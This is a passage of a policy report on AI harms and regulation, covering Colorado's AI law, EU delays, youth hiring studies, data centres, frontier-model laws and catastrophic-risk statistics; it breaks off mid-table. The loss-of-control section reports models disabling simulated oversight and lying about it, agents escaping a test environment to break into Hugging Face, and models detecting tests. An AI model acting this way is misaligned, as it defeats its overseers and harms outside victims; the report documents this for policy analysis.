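Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated discrimination in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis and the state's attorney general promised to revise it almost as soon as Polis signed it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Wilson Sonsini, *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later and passed it in under two weeks, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

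| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" | No mention of the term |
| Assessments | Risk and impact assessments, notices to the attorney general | Technical documentation from developers to the organisations that use their systems |
| Affected people | Notice, correction of data, appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, correction of data, human review |
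| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |
| Start | June 2026, after a delay; never applied | January 2027 |

The new law is broader in one respect, because it could cover simple arithmetic like Robodebt's, which a law about AI might not. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to help make decisions about someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits.

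Those who wanted a narrower law objected to the 2024 law's requirement that ordinary businesses that bought AI products, as well as the developers, produce analyses and disclosures. Technology companies and investors warned that this would drive work to other states. xAI argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague to obey, according to CFO Dive (2026), a business news site. The COMPAS dispute gives that argument some support, because a company could equalise one kind of error between groups and still be accused of discrimination over another. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

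Civil-rights and labour groups were divided. The ACLU of Colorado supported the replacement bill alongside the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Dennis Dougherty, who heads the Colorado branch of the union federation AFL-CIO, said the bill did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states. The unions objected to the loss of discrimination assessments and to the 60-day period for fixing violations. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but told The Colorado Sun (2026) that "black boxes" were deciding who gets hired and housed, and that people should be able to sue when these systems wrong them.

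The unions make a strong point about assessments. A rejected applicant can ask for a human to review one decision, but cannot see whether a system rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Finding that pattern takes data on all the applicants, and the new law drops the requirement to look for it. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and users. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

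### The European delay

The EU AI Act classes systems for hiring, welfare benefits, credit scoring and many police uses as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The amendments that banned nudification apps postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

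The European Commission argued that it would be unfair to hold companies to the rules before the technical standards explaining how to comply were ready. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, was among those that called the wider package a rollback of fundamental rights. Data protection and equality law still apply in the meantime. The Dutch regulator used data protection law to fine the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, but this was long after the harm had occurred. The AI Act's duties are meant to expose a biased system before anyone uses it.

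### Why attention fell

One possible explanation is that harm has declined, and parts of the record support this. The two largest scandals ended in 2019, so there are far fewer known victims than before. Detroit also shows that rules can work. Its police ran 136 face searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One of the 2023 searches led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit over an earlier wrongful arrest and agreed not to seek warrants based only on a face match and a photo line-up. According to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), searches have since fallen by 91%, which would leave about nine a year.

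Known wrongful arrests have not declined nationally, and Florida police account for several of the recent ones. In hiring and lending, no existing measure could show a decline in discrimination, so a drop in reports is weak evidence that people are suffering less of it.

Familiarity explains the news record better. The first wrongful arrest after a face match was surprising, but later cases resemble earlier ones. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the documented total at "at least nine", although all 14 arrests on the ACLU's list had already happened. Some of those cases had evidently drawn too little notice to enter a specialist's count. The growth in deepfake scams has also reduced every other category's share of incidents. That can't fully explain the decline, because Booth reports that both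 the number and share of discrimination incidents fell in 2025.

Neither explanation accounts for the laws. Colorado legislators stayed interested in automated decisions, debating them for two years, but retreated under pressure from technology companies, a lawsuit and the federal government. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, and notes that President Trump threatened in a December 2025 order to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court. Compliance costs also mattered, because a general duty to prevent discrimination applies to nearly every large employer, bank and landlord, giving them all a reason to object.

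The same legislatures were willing to regulate automated decisions one industry at a time. In the first half of 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. States also passed several laws limiting AI-driven pricing. Legislators treated an insurer's automated refusal as a consumer protection problem, so a count of discrimination laws would leave out the insurance laws. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition. Indiana has passed a limit similar to Detroit's, and a New Jersey committee has approved a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

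## Job losses and data centres

AI's socioeconomic and environmental harms include job losses and the strain data centres put on electricity and water supplies. This category shows the widest gap between news coverage and recorded incidents. It received the most coverage in the 2022 to 2024 news sample, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three such incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for any year from 2015 to 2025.

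Outlets in different countries and political camps covered these harms. Allaham and colleagues found that the share of articles covering them ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. Among American outlets, the share was highest for those moderately to the right (40%) and lowest for those furthest to the right (26%). Many people share the concern about jobs. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, cites a survey in which 62% of French people said AI puts jobs at risk.

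### Why gradual harms rarely become incidents

Gradual harms rarely meet the AIID's requirement of a specific event and an identifiable AI system. Suppose an accounting firm that used to hire 100 graduates a year starts using AI for routine work and hires 80. Twenty people miss out on jobs, but nobody can tell which of the rejected applicants they are. The loss has no specific date, and the firm may blame a weak economy.

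Electricity prices raise the same problem. Analysts can estimate how much data centres added to bills across a region, but they can't trace one family's extra $10 to one AI model because a household's bill also reflects fuel prices, repairs to power lines and other customers' demand.

Mass layoffs are easier to record because companies announce them on a particular date. Qantas's planned job cuts entered the OECD monitor this way. A record of such announcements would miss employers that stop hiring without dismissing anyone, which recent studies suggest is the main way AI is affecting young workers.

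### What the databases record about work

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour* (Ledford, 2025) searched both main databases for harm to workers. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it held in August 2024 and searched the news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "unemployment". The search found about 126 incidents. Ledford read the matching reports and kept the 57 (8% of the database) in which AI had already harmed people at work or put them at risk.

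Few of the 57 labour incidents in the AIID were about jobs disappearing. The incidents included automated dismissals, injuries, overwork and biased recruitment tools, such as Amazon's experimental hiring software, which ranked women below men. Only four matched the term "unemployment", compared with 21 for "hiring" and eight for "worker death". MIT's classification would put many of these cases under discrimination or system failures, which is why the AIID can contain so many labour incidents but almost no socioeconomic ones.

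The OECD monitor has a label for workers, which returned 600 American entries for January 2023 to August 2024, based on 6,744 news reports. Of these entries, 35% were marked as future threats, compared with 25% of all entries. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and Ledford notes that journalists covered the strikes heavily, regardless of how exposed the industry was to AI. The label also covers engineers under pressure to build AI systems, so it is not limited to people whom AI might replace.

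The 57 and the 600 count different things. Ledford chose the 57 by hand and excluded speculation, while software produced the 600 using a method that the OECD has since replaced. Neither figure can show how many people have lost work. Ledford doubts that incident reporting is enough for labour harms and suggests borrowing methods from fields such as epidemiology, which can measure a rise in disease without establishing what made each patient ill.

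### Three studies of employment

Researchers can make that kind of measurement with employment records. They rate occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and then compare more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three studies published between August and October 2026 used this method and got different results.

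| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Stanford University | Banque de France | Statistics Canada |
| Data | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | Permanent hires in more than 1,500 occupations | Labour force surveys |
| Young workers | Aged 22–25 | Aged 21–29 | Aged 15–29 |
| Result for young workers | Employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs | Hiring fell more in exposed jobs | Hiring fell less in exposed jobs |
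| Result for the whole workforce | No widespread displacement | No significant difference in headcount at firms that use AI heavily | No broad evidence of lower hiring or more people leaving jobs |

The American study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% figure compares the two:

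1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

The 19% figure is the employment gap between young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, not the share who lost their jobs. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and older workers show no comparable gap. More than a third of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Someone who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap by adding to employment in one group and reducing it in the other. Total employment in the age group was only about 2% below its 2022 level.

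Several findings point to AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

Other findings count against AI as the cause. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, which could mean that graduates face a weak job market for some other reason. But AI could also be hurting graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for changes in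 each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

The French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people fell most in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Some of the young people affected may have found temporary work or a job in another field, so the figure does not measure unemployment.

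Fewer people were also leaving permanent contracts in France, which helps explain how hiring could fall without a visible drop in total employment:

change in headcount = people hired − people leaving

If hires and departures fall by the same amount, headcount keeps growing or shrinking at the same pace as before. People who already have jobs keep them, while those trying to start a career find fewer openings.

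The Canadian results are harder to reconcile with an AI effect. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the rate fell from 4% to 3.3%, a drop of about 18%. In the jobs that AI could most easily take over, it fell from 3.2% to 3%, a drop of about 6%. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs it could most easily take over.

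Whether the fall in hiring for coding jobs looks like an effect of AI depends on the starting point. The hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had already fallen from above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian study's authors, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted. Mehdi also points to American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration, which affected the whole labour market.

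Hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell in all three countries, but the studies disagree on whether it fell more than in other jobs. The Canadian age group starts at 15 and so includes many students working in shops and restaurants, while the American sample covers only full-time workers, mostly at larger firms. A downturn in casual work could hide an AI effect in Canada, and a weak job market for graduates could look like an AI effect in the United States.

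The studies agree that mass displacement had not happened by mid-2026. This finding covers the workforce as a whole up to that date, and is limited evidence of what more capable AI systems will do. The evidence of harm to people entering exposed occupations is suggestive in two countries and weak in the third.

### Electricity, water and air

Data centres' effects are easier to measure than AI's effect on jobs, although most figures also cover data centres used for other purposes, such as storing photographs or running company websites. A 2024 report by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

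The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and customers ultimately pay the cost. Its independent market monitor recalculated the auction for the year starting in June 2025 as if data centres did not exist. It found that their existing and expected demand added $9.3 billion, or 63% of the total cost. That is roughly $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

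Higher demand does not always raise prices. Wiser and colleagues (2025), also at Lawrence Berkeley, found that American states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of their networks over more sales. Data centres are most likely to push up bills where the grid has little spare capacity, or where a utility builds plants and lines for them and charges all its customers for the construction.

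Data centres use little water by national standards. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that they consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than American public water systems withdraw in half a day. Power stations used about 12 times as much to generate the centres' electricity. But one large site can still strain the supply in a dry county, where it draws on the same water as farms and homes.

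Air pollution is more local still. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre for about a year before the county approved permanent permits for 15 of them in July 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, had counted as many as 35. The city commissioned tests that found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, one of the residents' main concerns. Nobody has published a reliable count of illnesses caused by the turbines.

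The Memphis case has a date, a company and a group of people who say they were harmed. But it fits the AIID poorly, because the turbines produced the pollution and would have done so whatever the computers were running.

### Laws on data centres

American states passed 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as a year earlier. But Brennen finds that both Republican and Democratic states were now restricting or supervising the industry, not just subsidising it.

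| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting other electricity customers | Oklahoma requires special rates so that large users cover their share of costs, including any left unpaid if they leave |
| Oversight | Alabama's utility regulator reviews large electricity contracts; Idaho limits where data centres can buy cooling water |
| Ending tax breaks | Washington removed an exemption for replacement equipment; Maine excluded data centres from a business equipment exemption |
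| Pausing construction | Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but it was vetoed; New York's was awaiting the governor's decision in July |

Neither moratorium was law by July, so the laws in force mostly set conditions for building data centres. Dozens of cities had gone further and paused construction, and a handful had banned it permanently.

### Few laws on job displacement

Job losses have led to far less legislation. Brennen's review of 2026 state AI laws covers chatbots, consumer protection, data centres and frontier models, but has no category for displaced workers. Few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined discussed employment in detail.

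The few measures on AI and job losses mostly try to collect information. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported that no company had ticked the box for automation in the first few months. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large companies tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. Incident databases cannot supply the second number, but the companies' figures would depend on their own accounts of why they did not hire.

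Data centres are much easier for legislators to act on than job losses. A data centre needs land, a grid connection and usually a local permit, so officials can impose conditions before construction starts. Its neighbours know they are affected and can attend the same council meeting. A company can leave a junior post unfilled without anyone's permission, and the people it would have hired have no reason to know one another.

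Legislators also have simpler remedies for data centres than for job losses. A state can make a data centre pay for its own power line or withdraw a tax break, and President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted those on data centres. To help displaced workers, legislators would have to choose among retraining, wage subsidies, higher taxes on automation and limits on AI itself, without knowing how many jobs AI had eliminated. A state that restricted automation might also lose employers to its neighbours. A separate AI law is less urgent because unemployment insurance and training schemes already help people who lose work for any reason. However, unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover graduates who have never had a job.

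The amount of legislation on each harm is therefore a poor guide to which is larger. Hundreds of people can object to a data centre before it is built, but economists found France's shortfall of 75,000 employment contracts a year only by comparing hiring across occupations.

Few incidents are recorded mainly because databases of events cannot count harms that appear only as a change in a price or a hiring rate. Data centres have imposed costs large enough to justify attention, and the fall in openings for young people in jobs exposed to AI deserves attention even while its cause is disputed. Employment data show that mass unemployment is not already under way, so news coverage that said it was would have been wrong. The incident count cannot show this, because it would have stayed near zero either way. Stanford's researchers now update their main employment figures every month, and a rise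 in displacement would appear there long before it produced many entries in the AIID.

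## Catastrophic risks from the most capable models

Some researchers fear that frontier models could help someone start a pandemic or permanently escape human control. Either disaster would be much harder to overlook than a fall in graduate hiring, because the news would report it within days. The incident databases contain no disaster of either kind because none has happened, but there have already been warnings, summits and laws about them.

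### From the extinction statement to state laws

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within months the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey figure that often appears in this debate: the median machine-learning researcher who responded saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

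California's legislature passed the first major state bill on these risks, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have let the attorney general sue over mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it judged models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. He then convened an expert group, which recommended transparency rules. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

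| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Signed; applies from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Main threshold | Over $100 million in training costs and 10²⁶ computing operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
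| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois uses similar categories. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists them as help with weapons, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

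The Illinois bill became law on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups worried about liability and the effect on open-source work. Wilson Sonsini places the safety plans and audits in a second wave of duties. In *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Greenberg Traurig expects many of the main obligations to begin in 2028.

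Few other states have followed. Brennen found that a handful introduced similar bills in 2026, but Connecticut passed only one narrow part, whistleblower protection. The Trump administration opposes state laws on frontier models, though it has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the US House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

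### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Critics soon objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. An essay in Undark suggested that companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them far less than dealing with the immediate harms of their products.

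*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates this claim into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment and a bigger role for technology executives in policy. The second is that these effects take attention from present harms. The paper questions both steps, arguing that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and that more investment need not mean less concern about bias or fraud. But it accepts that warnings could distract people if they dealt only with abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

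State laws offer little support for the claim that concern about extinction takes legislators' time away from other harms. California and New York passed the only two frontier-model laws of 2025, as well as that year's only two laws on companion chatbots. Across all states, legislatures passed 67 laws on deepfakes that year. If the claim were true, the two states most active on frontier models should have done less about other harms. These counts can't show what California and New York would have done without that concern, and they leave out hearings, staff time and research money.

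Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments on 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

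The table shows how the ratings of people who read existential-risk headlines differed from those of people who read none.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

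The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in May, suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some false alarms. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The June result and its p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any true fall was probably no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

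This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias or job losses. It is little evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a ten, whereas editors and committees have limited space and time and must choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question. Researchers could examine it by comparing reporters' assignments, hearing schedules and research grants before and after May 2023.

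### Cyberattacks

Of the dangers named in the frontier laws, AI-assisted cyberattacks have the best evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion campaign, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. The percentage is the company's own estimate of the work done by AI and does not measure the damage.

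The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is a survey of evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, and it reviews the Anthropic case among others. Google's security researchers had found experimental malware that used an AI model while the malware was running. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

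It is less clear that AI has made cyberattacks more damaging overall. One security company recorded an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year. But Bengio and colleagues think AI played a limited and probably secondary part in the growth of data theft, though it very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfake fraud. Better detection could also explain part of any increase.

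Their evidence ends in December 2025. By then, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. The World Internet Conference's later survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), lists criminal misuse and threats to critical systems among the risks that have already done considerable harm. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood.

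### Loss of control and the Hugging Face break-in

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities to cause such a situation. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done, but they still failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress.

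In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But a danger known mostly from laboratory tests had now led to a real incident, with an identifiable victim and a company that could be sued.

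Politicians reacted within days, and by 23 July House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill already under discussion (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, McDaniel reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

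Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the tests in question until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). All 15 are Republicans, although the states that had passed the three frontier-model laws had Democratic governors.

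A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit also relies on a California rule in force since January. Under that rule, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

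California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem. OpenAI survived these "loss-of-control incidents" and could describe them afterwards, so the count does not show that catastrophe was narrowly avoided each time.

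### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues describe no attack in which AI helped someone make or use a biological weapon. Their evidence comes from tests, studies and companies' precautions. In one study, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. During 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to make such weapons.

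Even if an AI model scores well on a written test, a beginner using it may not be able to build a working weapon, because they would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Some researchers have therefore run trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, using harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. One recent trial found that AI helped substantially. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. The law limits how realistic such trials can be. Governments also classify much of what they know, so a failed or abandoned attempt could have gone unreported, though a successful attack with many victims would be publicly known.

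### What five quiet years can show

A run of years without disaster is reassuring only if it is long enough for a disaster to have been likely. Suppose that every year carries the same chance p of a catastrophe, whatever happened in other years. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest yearly risk that fits the record at the usual 95% level is the one that would give such a quiet run only a 5% chance:

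(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For five years without an event, it gives 3/5, or 60% a year. The approximation is rough for such a short period, and solving the first equation exactly gives 45%.

| Quiet years | Rule of three | Exact upper bound on yearly risk |
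|---|---|---|
| 1 | No useful limit | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks so high that almost nobody believes in them. The 45% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the danger, because we would also expect the same record if the true risk were one in a million. Counting five years is generous, since ChatGPT has been public for only four.

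Airlines fly often enough to demonstrate a very low accident rate within a year. Price suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. By the rule of three, airlines would need 30 million flights without a serious accident to demonstrate that level of safety, which would take 300 days at about 100,000 flights a day.

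Counting conversations with AI instead of years does not solve the problem. If people hold N conversations a year, five years without a catastrophe contain 5N conversations, and the upper bound is 3/(5N) catastrophes per conversation. Multiplying by N conversations next year gives the same upper bound of 3/5 catastrophes for the year. If use is growing, the bound for next year is higher.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is plainly untrue of AI. The models of 2022 could not have carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so their harmless record is weak evidence about the safety of the models of 2027. If only the past year resembles the next one, n is 1 and the record rules out almost no level of risk. Better safeguards could also make the future safer than the past. Extinction poses a further problem because nobody would be left to record it,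 so any record that people can observe will show no extinction.

### What near misses and tests can add

Sceptics can reply that this reasoning can be used to defend any prediction of doom. The exact calculation gives the same upper bound of 45% for every disaster that has not happened in five years, however far-fetched, so it is no reason to worry about AI in particular. If no record could count against a warning, the warning needs evidence other than the record to support it.

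Five years without a catastrophe are good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but almost useless for deciding between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.1%, where much of the serious disagreement lies. Five such years have a 95% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1%, but only a 5% chance if it is 45%. Price argues that even a small chance of so large a loss deserves attention, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it carries the heavier burden of proof. Price answers the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost anything by saying that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The argument therefore depends on expert judgment, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely, with some calling loss of control implausible.

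Capability tests give better support for warnings because their results could also count against them. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Researchers can test a system's abilities and tendencies and inspect how it is deployed. A large trial in which beginners with AI did no better than beginners with the internet would count against warnings about biological weapons. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

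Near misses provide evidence from real use, and they are more common than disasters:

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

Counting these incidents puts only a loose limit on the risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents 80 times without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance of one per incident below 3/80, or about 4%. If all 80 happened in one year, the first equation's upper bound would be three disasters a year, which is no tighter than the bound from one year without a disaster. Investigators can learn more by finding out what kept each incident from becoming a catastrophe. Ten incidents that several independent safeguards would have caught are much less worrying than one that ended harmlessly by luck.

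METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. States will collect only part of this evidence under their new laws. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California nor New York requires public disclosure of individual reports, though California must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. California's definition of a reportable loss of control also requires death or injury, so a near miss may have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer. Internationally, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

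## What draws attention to some risks and not others

No single explanation fits all seven cases. Named victims and sudden events usually brought quick coverage, but the risks of job loss and human extinction got plenty of coverage without either. Whether legislators then acted depended more on how many companies a law would burden and whether existing law already covered the harm.

### Newspapers and causes of death

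The model for comparing attention with harm is a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), they counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year, and compared them with the official figures. They had a great advantage over anyone who studies AI, because public health statistics count deaths whether or not a newspaper reports them.

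| | Deaths | Articles |
|---|---|---|
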